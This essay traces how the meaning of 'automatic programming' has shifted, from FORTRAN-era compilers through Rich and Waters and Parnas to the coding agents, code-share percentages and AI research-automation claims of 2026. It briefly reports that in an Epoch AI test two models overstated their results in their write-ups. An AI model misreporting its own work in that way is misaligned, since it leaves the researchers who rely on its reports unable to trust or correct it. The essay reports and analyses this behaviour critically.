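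Rich and Waters described the popular hope for automatic programming as a "cocktail party" version. In it, a user who knows only the subject, such as accounting, writes a brief request, and a system designed with knowledge only of programming returns an efficient program, so nobody has to program any more. Rich and Waters thought this hope rested on several myths.

An automatic programming system needs knowledge of the subject, though one assumption was that it could do without it. People can describe something briefly only to a listener who knows at least as much about it as they do and can fill in what they leave out. Barstow's *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* drew a similar lesson from software that interprets oil-well measurements, where knowledge of the task seemed at least as important as skill in deduction. A system for everybody would therefore have to be an expert in every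 field, and in 1992 Rich and Waters saw no sign that artificial intelligence was close to that.

Designers therefore had to give something up. Those who built ever higher-level languages gave up on serving non-programmers. Others fully automated programming for non-programmers, but only in a narrow field, as Flash Fill did two decades later. A third group, including Rich and Waters, built assistants that left part of the work to a programmer.

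Another myth was that a request could be complete. Rich and Waters gave the example of withdrawing money from a cash machine. The customer inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an account and an amount, and the machine pays out. This description doesn't specify what appears on each screen, how quickly the machine must respond, how the bank protects its list of passwords from its own staff, or what happens if the line to the central computer fails halfway through. One could go on adding such details indefinitely. People sometimes compare a specification to a contract, but Rich and Waters replied that a contract works only if both sides act in good faith, since either can cheat while keeping to the letter. The program that returns |*a*| + |*b*| as a maximum likewise meets the wording of its specification but not the intent. An automatic system, they argued, would have to make reasonable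 assumptions about what the user had left out, and explain them so that the user could correct them.

Users also change their minds when they see a first version, and they want advice, such as a warning that a slightly looser requirement would allow a much faster program. Rich and Waters therefore expected programming to remain a conversation. They did not expect the amount of programming to shrink, because people would use most of the productivity gain to attempt larger systems. They compared future tools to vacuum cleaners rather than self-cleaning ovens, because the tools would save a lot of effort but still need someone to push them. They thought the goal of automatic programming had kept moving because expectations rose, and that the expectations of 1992 were probably beyond reach.

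### Parnas's objection

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, thought "automatic programming" had never meant anything more than better programming languages. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to build a defence against nuclear missiles. With his resignation he submitted eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), arguing that nobody could trust the software such a defence would need. One of them considers whether automatic programming could help.

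The oldest paper Parnas knew on automatic programming was Saul Gorn's "Is Automatic Programming Feasible?", written in the 1940s. Programmers then punched their instructions into paper tape and read the holes by eye. Gorn proposed that they write a code such as CLA and let the computer punch the holes, which Parnas's contemporaries would have called using an assembler. Later, "automatic programming" referred to FORTRAN and similar languages. In each case the programmer entered a specification and the computer produced the machine's version of it. Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

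Automatic programming was therefore obviously feasible, and the only real question was how efficient the resulting programs would be. Parnas argued that if the specification describes an algorithm, writing it is already programming, and little has changed. If it doesn't, the resulting program is usually "woefully inefficient", and he did not believe such programs would be practical for systems with limited computing power and strict deadlines.

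He wrote that better languages had made programs more reliable by reducing the detail programmers had to manage, but existing languages were already fairly good, so he expected no drastic improvement from another one. Specifications that leave out the algorithm might do more, though in his experience people made mistakes in writing those too. The designers of a missile defence system could not know in advance how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, so they could not write a trustworthy specification, and he wrote that automatic programming was no help at all without one.

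In his essay on artificial intelligence, Parnas noticed that the meaning of "artificial intelligence" shifts in a similar way. If AI means solving problems that previously required human intelligence, it has what he called a "sliding meaning". People in the Middle Ages thought arithmetic required intelligence, but it later came to be seen as mechanical. He observed that a problem stops counting as AI once people understand the program that solves it, though he did not accuse AI researchers of using a euphemism on that account.

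### Does it fit synthesis?

Parnas's sentence describes assemblers and compilers well. It is also more specific than the definition in the UT Austin notes, "more automatic than current practice", because it identifies what kind of thing the new system is.

Deductive synthesis fits Parnas's account less well. Its users wrote in a formal language, so one can call it programming in logic, as Parnas in effect did when he discussed specifications without algorithms. But the machine has a different job, because a practical program needs a method that the specification doesn't contain, and a person or machine has to invent it. Manna and Waldinger, for example, specified sorting by asking for an ordered list with the same items as the original. A program could satisfy this by trying every arrangement, but ten items have 3,628,800 arrangements. Parnas acknowledged this difficulty with the word "inefficient",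 though his word "euphemism" obscures it. QA3's trouble with sorting suggests that he was right to doubt that the machines of his day could do much of the inventing.

Synthesis from examples is a stronger counterexample. A text in a programming language determines, within narrow limits, what the program should do, and a compiler that changes this is faulty. The pair (425)-706-7709 and 425-706-7709 determines very little, because a vast number of programs fit it and give different results for other entries. A defender of Parnas could reply that the examples and the ranking rules together form a language because they pick out one program, which is true in a formal sense. But users write examples without knowing the ranking rules, and if Microsoft improved the rules, the same examples could produce a different program without either version being faulty. If "language" covers any input that leads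 to a program, Parnas's claim is true of every possible system and therefore uninformative.

The system underlying Flash Fill could flag a likely mistake in a user's examples, whereas a compiler has no similar basis for flagging a valid statement. In one test, a user who was shortening surnames to initials typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones. The system found no sensible rule that would treat this entry differently from the others, so it set the example aside, learned the program from the rest and asked whether the user had meant "Kimberly, J."

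The same goes for a system that has to work out an incomplete request. Rich and Waters described in English a small function that should return the value of an octal (base 8) number in a piece of text, or −1 if the text contains no such number. They left open whether the number could have a minus sign. If it could, a result of −1 might mean either that the text contained −1 or that it contained no number. In their own version of the program, they assumed that signs were not allowed. A system that starts from the English description has to detect the ambiguity and either resolve it or ask the user. In doing so, it decides part of what the program is for, as the expert and the systems analyst did in the accounting example. Parnas's description covers the compiler in Balzer's definition, and perhaps the translation that precedes it, but not the work of finding out what the user wants.

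His point about trust still holds. Flash Fill works because the user can recognise a correct phone number, and a conversation about requirements works only if someone in it knows, or can find out, what the program should do. Nobody could know or find that out for a battle against unknown missiles, whatever form the specification took.

For ordinary software, where somebody usually does know, the obstacle in 1992 was more practical. Rich and Waters thought English attractive for such requests mainly because it has a huge vocabulary and lets a user start with a vague request and then refine it. But they judged that conversation in English was far beyond the machines of the time, and that few researchers in automatic programming were working on it.

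## Coding agents and the share of code written by machines

Conversing with a computer in English, which Rich and Waters thought far beyond the machines of 1992, is now an ordinary way to program. In a 2025 survey cited by Chan and colleagues, 47 per cent of developers used AI tools every day. These tools depend on language models, neural networks trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. Public code is full of English comments followed by the code they describe, so a model that predicts well what follows a comment has to produce code that matches it. A programmer can therefore type an informal request and get a program back, without writing axioms or supplying examples.

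### From completing a line to finishing a task

OpenAI trained Codex, an early model for writing code, on public code in 2021. GitHub used it in Copilot, an editing tool that suggested the next few lines for the programmer to accept, change or ignore. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave Codex 164 small Python problems. Each consisted of the opening of a function and a description in English, and the researchers ran tests on the code Codex wrote. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it wrote at least one program that passed for 70.2 per cent. Codex could often write a correct program if given many attempts, but it couldn't run the tests to find out which of its programs was correct.

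A coding agent combines a language model with an ordinary program that carries out the model's commands. The model writes a command in an agreed format, for example to open a file or run a test. The program executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next command. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) contrasts the short, self-contained exchanges of a chatbot with the work of an agent, which can continue on its own for minutes or hours.

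Suppose a programmer gives an agent Rich and Waters's request for a function that returns the value of an octal number in a piece of text, or −1 if the text contains none. The work might go like this:

| What the agent does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Writes a function that finds the first run of digits between 0 and 7 and converts it from base 8 | The function is ready to test |
| Writes three tests and runs them | "size 17" gives 15 and "no size" gives −1, as expected, but "size 19" gives 1 where the test expects −1 |
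| Reads the error and changes the function to reject a run of digits with an 8 or 9 beside it | The function is ready to test again |
| Runs the tests again | All three pass |

The failed test exposed a mistake, since 19 is not an octal number. But if the text contains "−1", the revised function ignores the minus sign and returns 1, and none of the tests covers that case. The agent wrote both the function and the tests, so the same misunderstanding can affect both. A good agent might notice that the request doesn't mention signs and ask about them, which no FORTRAN compiler could do, but it might also guess. PROW's proofs guaranteed that a program met its specification, whereas these tests show only that the function gave the right answers in three cases.

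Agents became much more useful in late 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, thought that the models of that period, including Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had crossed a threshold that let them solve many harder coding problems. He now makes most changes to his own projects through pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program's code. He has an agent open each pull request, works on it with the agent until the feature is complete, and then merges it. One of the two agents he names is OpenAI's Codex, which reuses the name of the company's 2021 model.

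Other people supervise many agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a scale of AI adoption published by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's agent Claude Code. He puts Anthropic on the third step, where people intervene only when something goes wrong, and says it is moving towards a fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents and hundreds or thousands run at a time.

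### Sanfilippo's automatic programming

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, wrote on his blog, antirez, around the end of January 2026 that he had begun to call writing software with AI assistance "Automatic Programming", reviving the old name. He added that he expected it to become "just 'the process of writing software'", which would mean the name disappearing again, as it had for compilers.

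Sanfilippo mainly wanted to distinguish automatic programming from vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in very general terms and accepts more or less whatever the model produces. In what he calls automatic programming, the programmer has a definite idea of the software and steers the model towards it, sometimes telling it how to write a particular function. He regards the resulting code as his own. In July he repeated on antirez that automatic programming does not mean typing a prompt and letting the machine write. Elsewhere on antirez he wrote that it brings large gains in speed only for certain uses and in "the right hands".

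Sanfilippo's use of "automatic programming" nearly reverses the old one, because he applies the phrase to work that is less automatic than vibe coding. The old "cocktail party" version, in which a non-programmer makes a brief request, is much closer to vibe coding. His use fits the continuing conversation that Rich and Waters expected better than it fits the hope they were criticising.

Sanfilippo's use of "automatic programming" doesn't show that programmers in general have gone back to the phrase. Willison files his posts on the subject under "AI-assisted programming", a term that implies that a person is still programming, and calls vibe coding the less responsible part of it. Sanfilippo thinks people still have to supply the vision: "Programming is now automatic, vision is not (yet)." By "programming" he must mean writing code, because he says that deciding what the code should do is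 a fundamental part of the process.

### Three-quarters of the code

Companies usually describe the change with a percentage. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code. Earlier in 2026, Chan and colleagues put Google's figure at 50 per cent.

Backus's 1958 estimate of FORTRAN's share of machine instructions was the same kind of figure. In the 47-statement trial, the compiler generated all of the machine code, as compilers do for nearly all software today. Nobody concludes that programming has been fully automated since the 1960s, because "code" now means the text that people used to write, in languages such as Python. If programmers wrote only English requests from now on, AI's share of the Python would reach 100 per cent and stay there, however much work the requests took.

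The percentage is ambiguous even if everyone agrees on the layer. A programmer who used to write 100 lines a week might now write 25 while an agent writes the other 75. Or she might still write 100 while the agent adds 300 lines of tests and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI's share is 75 per cent in both cases, but it has taken over some of her work only in the first. To tell the cases apart, a company would have to report the number of lines people write as well as the share.

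The share of code written by machines doesn't show who decided what the code should do, or who checked and corrected it. Some companies have begun to publish figures that come closer to measuring this. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Bodkin and colleagues explain that "leading" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work. AI can therefore write at least three-quarters of a company's code while leading about a quarter of its research and development work.

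Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can approve a result without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Programmers also stopped reading machine code decades ago, and Chan and colleagues note that compiler bugs are rare. But an English request, unlike a FORTRAN statement, leaves many decisions to the agent, and someone who doesn't read the agent's code may never learn what those decisions were. Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average.

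Bodkin and colleagues propose an oral examination, in which an independent auditor would select a piece of research work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop until they could. Unlike a count of lines of code, such an audit would measure how far people still direct the work. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for overseeing leading AI companies that requires this kind of understanding for development to continue.

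### Google's code and Google's research

In October 2026 Google DeepMind treated the writing of code and the pace of research as separate questions. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers one of its new models, found that AI was automating some components of AI research while humans remained involved, but it found no significant acceleration of the whole process.

These findings are compatible with AI writing at least three-quarters of Google's new code, because an agent can write every line of a change and still need a person to redirect it. If agents wrote every line of 100 changes but people had to redirect them in 90, a company could accurately say either that AI wrote all of the code or that AI completed 10 per cent of the changes without a person's help. Most readers would infer much more automation from the first statement.

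Argon had scored above Google's earlier trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AI more of the credit, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The article uses that phrase for AI systems that help scientists to design, train and debug new ones, though it often suggests systems that build their successors largely alone. Google's report had already found help of that kind in October, so the disagreement is over how much it contributed, and the interview includes no measurement that would overturn the earlier finding. By contrast, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that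 progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

### More code, and how much more software?

Even an accurate count of code doesn't measure how much useful software was produced. Suppose a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of pull requests per developer doubles while the share that the firm later reverses stays the same. That would be good evidence that the additional code wasn't simply bad, but weaker evidence that the developers accomplished twice as much, because they may have split the same work into smaller pull requests to meet the target. The reversal rate also leaves out problems that no one has noticed.

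Releases, the versions of a program that reach its users, are closer to the purpose of the code than coding activity is, and their number may grow more slowly. If coding activity tripled while releases rose by half, each release would involve twice as much coding as before.

Some of that extra coding might improve the releases without increasing their number. But a release also depends on work that agents may not speed up as much, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and persuading people to use it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development at the company if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

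### What agents do at OpenAI

AI research has its own version of this problem, and OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so a researcher who keeps four agents busy for six hours uses three agent-workdays, whether or not the agents solve the problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described the same figure as three days of research output for each day that people worked, but OpenAI had measured how long its agents ran, which is an input.

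OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, using categories from Epoch AI that range from deciding what to study to communicating the results. In January, most of the text was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, particularly technical help and the monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. The amount of text probably understates the importance of planning, because a decision to abandon a project may take only one sentence. The agents do seem to have helped with technical problems, since researchers posted fewer questions to one of the main internal support channels and one team stopped holding office hours.

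OpenAI had an AI system examine researchers' sessions, judge whether the agents succeeded, and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which could inflate the reported success rate. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50 per cent, but the true rate would be 40 per cent if all the uncertain tasks failed.

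OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The results varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed in 75 per cent of those that involved code for inference (running a finished model for its users). Agents did better at monitoring a process than at building something, which is surprising if one thinks of them mainly as writers of code.

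The 46 per cent applies only to tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers learn what agents do well and give them more of it, the rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. Researchers who come to trust the agents may also give them harder work, which would lower the rate. A doubling in seven months is probably too large to be explained only by changes in what researchers delegate, particularly as the comparison is between tasks of similar length, but it doesn't measure progress on the work researchers still do themselves.

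OpenAI's spending on agents also rose quickly. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by the November report, and Udinmwen put the heaviest use at $23,000. Grendel1209 (2026) commented on the charts in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, observing that lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 doubted that eight times the code meant eight times the productivity, and found it strange that experiments had barely increased. A shortage of computing power could explain this, since every experiment needs processors as well as code. OpenAI had warned in September that computing power limits progress and that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' time. If writing code takes 40 per cent of a project's time, an agent that did it instantly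 and perfectly would still leave 60 per cent of the work.

### Inventing a training method

Completing a task that a researcher has defined is also different from having a good idea. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with good ideas in AI research (Owen 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. It scored them by the share of the human method's improvement they achieved, so a method that added five points where the human method added ten would score 50 per cent. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2 per cent. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups.

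Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. Any test of this kind soon has the same problem, because it depends on a human method too recent for the models to have read about. Owen answered no to the question in his title, but he based that answer on a single method and on models that both companies have since replaced, so it is a poor guide to how long the answer will remain true.

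### The automated research intern

OpenAI nevertheless announced in the report of 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of having an automated research intern. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he believed the company would have one by September 2026.

OpenAI defined a "research intern" as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The report cites the 2025 announcement for the goal and the date but cites no earlier document for the definition, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI settled on it before looking at the results. Gear Live (2026) complained that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

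The definition is reasonable, since human interns usually work on problems somebody else has chosen and need a good deal of help. But most of the report's figures measure things the definition doesn't mention: how much researchers used agents, how much code they wrote and how many experiments they ran. The success rates are relevant, but the longest tasks discussed in the report's text would take a person four to eight hours, and people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful ones. The definition refers to tasks of a few days, which are several times longer. OpenAI may well have seen agents complete such tasks, since its definition requires only that the system can do some of them, with no minimum success rate and no limit on human direction.

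"Intern" could also be read more strictly, as a comparison between the system and a person. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, made that comparison in July when he told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI could have tested this by giving the same projects to agents and interns and having researchers judge the results without knowing who had done them. Brown's opinion is informed, but he works for the company that sells the model. His comparison also leaves out one of the main reasons for hiring interns, which is that some of them become researchers.

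OpenAI's declaration that it had an intern did not oblige anyone to introduce safeguards, so the loose definition did the public little harm. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI writes in its report that the system would work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Neither description specifies how much supervision would disqualify the system as a researcher.

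## How a definition moves while its words stay the same

OpenAI's phrase "under human supervision" could describe a researcher who approves every experiment or one who reads a summary once a week. If researchers come to supervise their agents less closely, the phrase will still apply without being edited. The meaning of "automatic programming" changed in much the same way, for several reasons that didn't all shift it in the same direction.

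### Five kinds of shift

Some definitions compare a system with current practice, so what they cover changes as practice does. One example is "more automatic than current practice", from the UT Austin notes. The standard can change quickly. By Backus's account, a system could be called automatic programming in 1953 for letting programmers enter numbers in decimal. A year later, *Digital Computers* (Adams, Gill and Combelic, 1954), the notes for a summer course at MIT, described decimal addresses as the "first sophistication" in methods that had already developed much further.

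The name of a job can also shift to whatever work people still do. In 1957 Backus and his colleagues thought that planning a calculation was often a small job compared with coding it. In his essay *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) thought the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing the ideas behind a program. He considered the labour of expressing them in a programming language much less important. Both views may have been right at the time, because compilers removed much of that labour between 1957 and 1986. Ian Cooper makes a similar distinction in a post on his blog, Staccato Signals, about the AI models released since December 2025. He argues that the agent is now the coder, while the engineer who works with it is still the programmer.

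Larry Tesler, who designed early user interfaces at the research centre PARC, noticed the same thing about the word "intelligence". People usually quote his remark as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", and call the pattern the AI effect. But in *CV*, a page on his website, Tesler writes that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", in about 1970. The oldest work he lists as citing the remark is Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* of 1979. His page is the best evidence for the wording, but it is a recollection, and he points to no document from 1970.

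In the popular version, AI can never succeed because each success stops counting as AI. In Tesler's own version, AI can succeed as often as it likes, and people respond by changing what they mean by intelligence. He thought they did this because many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so anything a machine or an animal can do must be something else. Parnas thought instead that a problem stops counting as AI once people understand the program that solves it. The two explanations have different implications for today's language models, which do many things that used to require human intelligence, though nobody fully understands how. Parnas's explanation implies that people would keep calling these models AI, while Tesler's implies that people would deny the models are intelligent, and it is possible to do both.

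A third kind of shift affects what counts as the program. When IBM (1954) announced its plans for FORTRAN, the user was to supply a "concise formulation of a problem" and the 704 would produce a "program", which meant machine instructions. By 1958 Backus was also calling the user's text a FORTRAN program. IBM's 1961 manual had separate headings for the "source program", which a person wrote, and the "object program", which the compiler produced from it. The compiler's job hadn't changed. But "the machine writes the program" accurately described that job in 1954, and by 1961 it was true only of the object program. Most people now use "program" on its own to mean the source program.

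Sometimes people replace the test they care about with one that is easier to apply. Benington, who presented *Production of Large Computer Programs* (1956) at a Navy symposium that June, recalled that the common goal there was to produce instructions for less than a dollar a line. But a customer wants a working system at a lower total price, which a lower cost per line doesn't guarantee. Suppose a program has 1,000 instructions and costs $2,000, or $2 a line. If a clumsy compiler uses 2,500 instructions for the same job at the same total cost, the price falls to 80 cents a line, but nobody has saved any money. Backus's evidence that FORTRAN cut costs to a quarter also relied on cost per instruction, but he addressed this problem by reporting that FORTRAN and hand-coded programs for the same job were about equally long.

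Sellers often apply a name to products that do not yet meet its definition. In June 1954 a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, chaired by Hopper and with Backus as a member, tried to standardize the field's vocabulary. *First Glossary of Programming Terminology* (Adams, Backus and colleagues, 1954) reserved "automatic programming" for techniques in which the computer helps to plan a problem as well as to code it. A technique that only turned a convenient description of the steps into efficient instructions was "automatic coding". By this standard A-2 and FORTRAN were arguably automatic coding systems, because their users still planned the calculation. Hopper and Backus had helped to write the stricter definition, but both worked for computer manufacturers. Hopper ran an automatic programming department at UNIVAC, and Backus called FORTRAN automatic programming in 1958.

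Easy tests and ambitious sellers lead people to declare success too early. When people redefine the job or compare a system with current practice, they usually declare success late or never, because the remaining work always looks like the real work. But comparing a system with current practice can also lead people to declare success too early. If programmers who rely on agents lose some of their skill, as Shen and Tamkin's experiments suggest they might, a model could overtake current practice partly because practice had got worse. A change in what counts as the program can also mislead in either direction, since compilers wrote all the machine instructions but none of the FORTRAN.

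### A job that keeps shrinking

Suppose a programming job takes 100 hours, with 60 spent on coding, 20 on debugging and 20 on deciding what the program should do. One tool automates 90 per cent of the coding, and a later one automates half of the debugging.

| | Coding | Debugging | Deciding | Hours left for people | Automated, as a share of the original job | Automated by this tool, as a share of the job just before it |
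|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 0% | |
| After the first tool | 6 | 20 | 20 | 46 | 54% | 54% |
| After the second tool | 6 | 10 | 20 | 36 | 64% | 22% |

Both percentages in the last row are correct. The second tool saves 10 hours, which is 10 per cent of the original job but about 22 per cent of the 46 hours that people still worked when it arrived.

The choice between them matters if a rule takes effect once machines do half of a programmer's job. On the original weights, the first tool triggers the rule, and the second takes automation further past the threshold. But somebody who joined the firm after the first tool may think of the 46 hours as the whole job, and on that basis the second tool automates well under half. This could repeat with every new tool. If each one takes over 40 per cent of the work people still do, five tools leave them with 0.6⁵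 of the original job, or about 8 per cent. Machines then do 92 per cent of it, although no single tool took over half of the work that remained when it was introduced.

Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar choice. A fixed-basket price index tracks the cost of the same goods every year, such as those an average household bought in 1954. A re-weighted index updates the list as households change what they buy. In the programming example, the tasks are like the goods, and the hours they take are like the prices. An index of the original tasks falls from 100 to 46 with the first tool and to 36 with the second. If the index restarts at 100 after the first tool, the second lowers it only to about 78.

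Statisticians who update the weights can still recover the total change by linking the periods, which means multiplying their changes together. 0.46 × 0.78 gives 0.36, the same answer as the fixed basket. The two methods agree exactly here because the list of tasks never changes. With real prices they usually differ somewhat. The total leaves out the earlier automation only if someone updates the weights without linking the periods.

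Current weights are also the right ones for predicting how much the next tool will help. After the first tool, even a perfect coding system could save only 6 of the remaining 46 hours. Brooks used this kind of argument in 1986. He divided programmers' work into an essential part, devising the ideas, and an accidental part, expressing them for a machine. Unless the accidental part took up more than nine-tenths of all effort, eliminating it could not make programmers ten times as productive. He therefore predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade, but thought a sustained effort on many fronts should. A rule applied to each development separately would never detect a tenfold gain of that kind.

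### Three clauses from 1954

Nobody wrote a formal test for automatic programming in 1954, but we can imagine three clauses such a test might have included and ask how a fair judge would rule on each in 1960 and in 2026.

**"Machines do the work of coders."** A judge looking for coders in 1960 would have found very few. *The Myth of the Coder* (Bullynck and de Mol, 2023) examines how people used the words "programming" and "coding" in the period, and reports that the two activities were easy to distinguish but that the same person usually did both. At an MIT conference in 1954, only 8 of more than 50 participants said that their groups distinguished coders from programmers. A 1959 government survey listed 13 occupations in electronic data processing, none of which was the job of turning flow charts into machine instructions.

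Bullynck and de Mol trace the idea of a separate coder largely to Hopper's promotion of automatic coding. Three 1955 articles by Hopper and her team account for about 60 per cent of the uses of "coder" that Bullynck and de Mol counted in trade magazines between 1954 and 1960. Hopper (1955) wrote that automatic coding could release the coder from most of the drudgery of producing instructions. Bullynck and de Mol argue that she treated the coder's work as a separate job because a machine could now do it. Their evidence for her motive is indirect, but there is a real danger in defining a job as the part of the work that a machine can already do, because the claim that a machine can do the job is then true by definition.

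The judge could instead take the clause to mean the activity of coding. Backus reported that in April 1958 more than half of 26 installations surveyed were using FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. He also wrote that automatic systems for business data still faced several difficult problems. So in 1960 the clause was largely true of scientific work and probably not of business. In 2026 it is true everywhere if "coding" means what it meant in 1954. If it means writing Python, the answer depends on whose work the judge examines. Communications of the ACM's *The End of the Coder?* reports that Boris Cherny of Anthropic said AI generates all of his code, while the companies' overall figures for AI-generated code start at about three-quarters. Whether the clause is true varies with the reading because it names a kind of worker without listing the tasks or fixing their date.

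**"A problem is solved at half the 1954 cost."** This clause is much easier to judge because it names a quantity and a date. In 1957 Backus and colleagues put the preparation of a problem at about two-thirds of the total cost. At exactly two-thirds, FORTRAN's fourfold saving in preparation would halve the total, so for a judge in 1960 who considered FORTRAN alone, the answer would have depended on how the figures were rounded. But the clause doesn't restrict the cause of the saving, so faster computers would count too, and with them the answer was probably yes.

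By 2026, better hardware could almost have met the clause by itself. Brooks estimated that the computing a dollar of hardware could do had grown a millionfold in 30 years. Machine time made up about half the cost of a problem in IBM's 1954 breakdown, and a millionfold improvement removes practically all of it, so the total would fall to about half even without compilers. With compilers, it falls far below half for any problem that people were solving in 1954. The result is less clear if "a problem" means an average present-day problem. Rich and Waters expected people to use most of their productivity gains to build larger systems, and a large system in 2026 may well cost more than any program did in 1954. The clause also doesn't mention inflation.

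IBM instead promised less than "half the cost that would be required without such a system". This counterfactual baseline rules out credit for cheaper hardware, but it becomes harder to measure as the tool succeeds. In 1958 the Service Bureau Corporation could compare FORTRAN with machine code because its staff were still writing both. Almost nobody in 2026 writes whole programs by hand in machine code, so a judge would have to guess what that work would cost.

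**"No programmer is needed."** Whether this clause was met depends almost entirely on the meaning of "programmer". In the 1954 glossary, Adams and colleagues defined programming as planning a computation "from the asking of a question to the delivery of the results", which included numerical analysis and fitting the work into an existing system. By that definition, the clause failed in 1960. Rich and Waters observe that FORTRAN let many more scientists use computers without hiring a programmer, but those scientists did the programming themselves. A judge who took "programmer" to mean a hired specialist could have accepted the clause for thousands of their problems.

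In 2026 an agent can take a small request from question to result, so the clause now holds for many small programs even on the glossary's definition, but not yet for programming in general. In January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that models might be able to perform all software engineering tasks from start to finish in six to twelve months. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two- to four-hour tasks in its study without help. It is unclear whether the clause covers some programs, which developers achieved long ago, or every program, in which case one exception is enough to make it false.

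Another reading makes the definition impossible to meet. If a programmer is anyone who tells a computer what to do, the person who types the request is a programmer. Experts don't seem to have a settled definition that would exclude this reading. *What Is Programming?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the surprise of two programming teachers when colleagues in Uppsala asked them what it means to program.

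The cost clause is the easiest of the three to judge, but it is also the one that cheaper hardware could nearly meet without any automatic programming. Despite its precision, it may therefore not measure what its author cared about.

### Correction and evasion

An AI research threshold carries duties, which the name "automatic programming" never did. One would therefore expect companies to use impressive names loosely when they bring no obligations, as OpenAI did with "research intern", and strictly when they do. Companies could do this without being dishonest, since both kinds of definition leave room for judgment. A threshold could probably drift further towards never being met than the history of automatic programming suggests. But a company also has a reputation to protect, and Anthropic's statement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold shows that the incentive to delay doesn't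 always prevail.

Definitions sometimes need revising. The MIT course notes list eight steps in preparing a program: analysing the problem, planning, coding, typing, trying, debugging, running and analysing the results. Using this fixed list to measure automation would have been clear, but today it would still mean counting automated tape punching as progress and leaving out the review of machine-written code.

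An omission of that kind can change whether a rule applies. Suppose that in the 100-hour example people also have to spend 15 hours reviewing the tools' work. They now work 51 hours rather than 36, so the tools have saved 49 per cent of their time, but the original weights still give 64 per cent. A rule that takes effect at 50 per cent would apply under the original wording but not under a revised one that counted the reviewing. If the rule is meant to detect when programmers have lost half of their work, the revised wording is better, even though it suits a company that would prefer the rule not to apply.

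The 1954 committee told readers that its definitions might change and let them take part in the revision. It called its glossary "at best tentative and incomplete", enclosed a questionnaire on every term, and aimed to publish a new edition in May 1955.

A change in a rule's meaning is a correction if the reason for it comes from the rule's original purpose and would have justified the change whichever way it moved the verdict. It is an evasion if the only reason for it is the verdict it produces. This test applies even when nobody edits the text, because a company that starts to read "a programmer's job" as the job as it is this year has still changed the rule.

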